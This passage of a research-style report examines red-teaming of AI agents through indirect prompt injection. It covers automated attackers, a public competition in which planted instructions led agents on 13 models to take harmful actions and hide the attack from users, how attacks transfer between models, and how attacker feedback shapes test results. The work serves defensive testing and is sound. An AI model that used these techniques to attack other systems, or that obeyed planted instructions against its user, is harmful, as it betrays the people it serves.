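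That comparison is between long deliberation and AutoPI's one-sentence diagnoses, not between traces and scores. The estimate also counts only the text that the models generated, not the traces they read. But it shows how misleading a count of attempts can be. The gap in speed was even larger. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, two GPUs produced about 100 AutoPI attempts per minute and about two PIMiner attempts, partly because PIMiner has to finish one attempt on a scenario before starting the next. Independent attempts can all run at once, so best-of-N may finish first even when it uses more compute.

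### What an outsider can see

A developer testing its own system can record everything, including token probabilities and hidden reasoning, and OpenAI gives GPT-Red much of this. Outsiders usually see less and get no evaluator's score. An outsider attacking a chatbot can read its replies and judge them. An outsider who plants a message for someone else's email agent sees only the effects that reach the outsider. In the earlier example, no file arrives after either run, so the outsider can't tell the refusal in Run A from the blocked address in Run B. If the goal had been to delete the file, the outsider might not have known even if the attack had worked.

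For this reason, *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that a realistic attacker has to tune attacks on substitute models and then transfer them to the target. The attacker may also be able to open an account with the same product, test attacks on that account and read whatever the product displays. This could reveal tool calls and error messages, but probably not the victim's settings or the company's private tools.

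*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that showed human attackers more than attackers usually see. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions for agents running on 13 models. They could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which harmful action they had to trigger. After each attempt, they saw the agent's response and could request a verdict, which included a score for each criterion. They requested one for about a quarter of the attempts.

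Most scenarios used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model graded the final response from 0 to 10, mainly on whether it hid the attack from the user. The language model received the agent's last round of tool calls and text, but not its reasoning or the planted instructions. Withholding those instructions made it harder for participants to manipulate the judge. Participants therefore knew some things the judge didn't, and could reject obvious failures before evaluation.

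The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts that nobody submitted counted as failures, so a few successes may be missing. For most models, the rate stayed roughly constant as attempts accumulated. Reading the responses did not make participants as a group much more efficient, although people joining or switching models could hide individual improvement. Everyone received the same kind of feedback, so we can't tell from the competition how much the feedback helped.

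Dziemian and colleagues call their conditions more permissive than real ones and treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against attackers who keep trying. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The competition also excluded multi-turn attacks, in which an outsider could adapt to the agent's responses.

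### Do attacks transfer to other targets?

An outsider who practises on a substitute needs the attack to work on the real target too. The competition's organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 of its models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus.

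Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses. The scenarios may also explain part of the difference. The Opus attacks came only from scenarios in which Opus failed at least once, and those may be easier in general. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which would inflate the transfer rates.

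Trained attackers can transfer to new models too. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trains one by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models, then tests it on six others without further training. It beat a fixed attack on all six with a single attempt. Damianakis and Psounis later ran this attacker on Qwen3.6-35B, which was not used in its training, and it broke 84.1 percent of scenarios with equal compute. On Claude Haiku 5.5 it broke only 5 of 97, one more than a stock attack broke in a single try.

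Evidence on whether lessons learned from traces transfer is weaker. PIMiner built its strategy library while attacking Qwen3.6-35B, and it also broke just 5 scenarios on Haiku 5.5. Poor transfer may have contributed, but AutoPI, which attacks each target from scratch, broke only 6. None of these studies tests whether attacks tuned on traces transfer better or worse than attacks tuned on scores.

What an attacker learns about a system may stop working even on that system once it changes. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, trying jailbreaks in a fixed order, ranked by earlier success rates, worked on 77 percent of requests to GPT-5.2 within five attempts. With Llama Guard added, the same order worked on 19 percent. Llama Guard stopped many attacks regardless of their order, but the outdated ranking accounted for part of the drop, since the method that combined fresh verdicts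 with a language model's advice still worked on 34.6 percent.

### Choosing feedback for a purpose

A developer looking for as many faults as possible has little reason to withhold traces from the attacker. The search also requires a record of which kinds of attack have already worked, because a success score doesn't measure variety. Damianakis and Psounis compared two versions of AutoPI, each with up to 529 attempts per scenario. The version that reworked a strong stock attack broke 67.0 percent of scenarios but succeeded with only 20 of the 34 catalogued techniques. The version that tried every technique in turn broke 42.9 percent of scenarios and succeeded with 31 techniques.

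To estimate the risk from outsiders, a test should show the attacker only what an outsider would see and set the number of attempts according to the chance of getting caught. A reasonable test might let the attacker practise with traces on a copy of the product, then allow a few attempts on the full system with only outward effects visible. Damianakis and Psounis gave their attackers the user's task, the success verdict and hundreds of attempts, and they warn that their results do not estimate real-world risk.

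When developers compare models, the attacker should get the same kind of feedback about each. If one model displays its reasoning and another hides it, the first may look less secure because the attacker learns more from each failure. In tests by Kang and colleagues, removing the target's reasoning lowered attack success rates by 6 to 17 points. Using a fixed set of attacks avoids this problem, but the results depend on where the attacks came from. In the competition, attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but when the organisers reran the collected attacks, Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier were both more vulnerable.

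For training data, the variety of attacks matters more than the number that succeed. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which developers trained a model on additional attacks that clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent. Developers can use confirmed outcomes to keep failed attacks out of the training data, and traces to find the step at which the model should have ignored the instruction. AutoPI produces a varied collection of attacks labelled by technique, but nobody has reported whether training on it makes a model more robust than training on a narrower collection.
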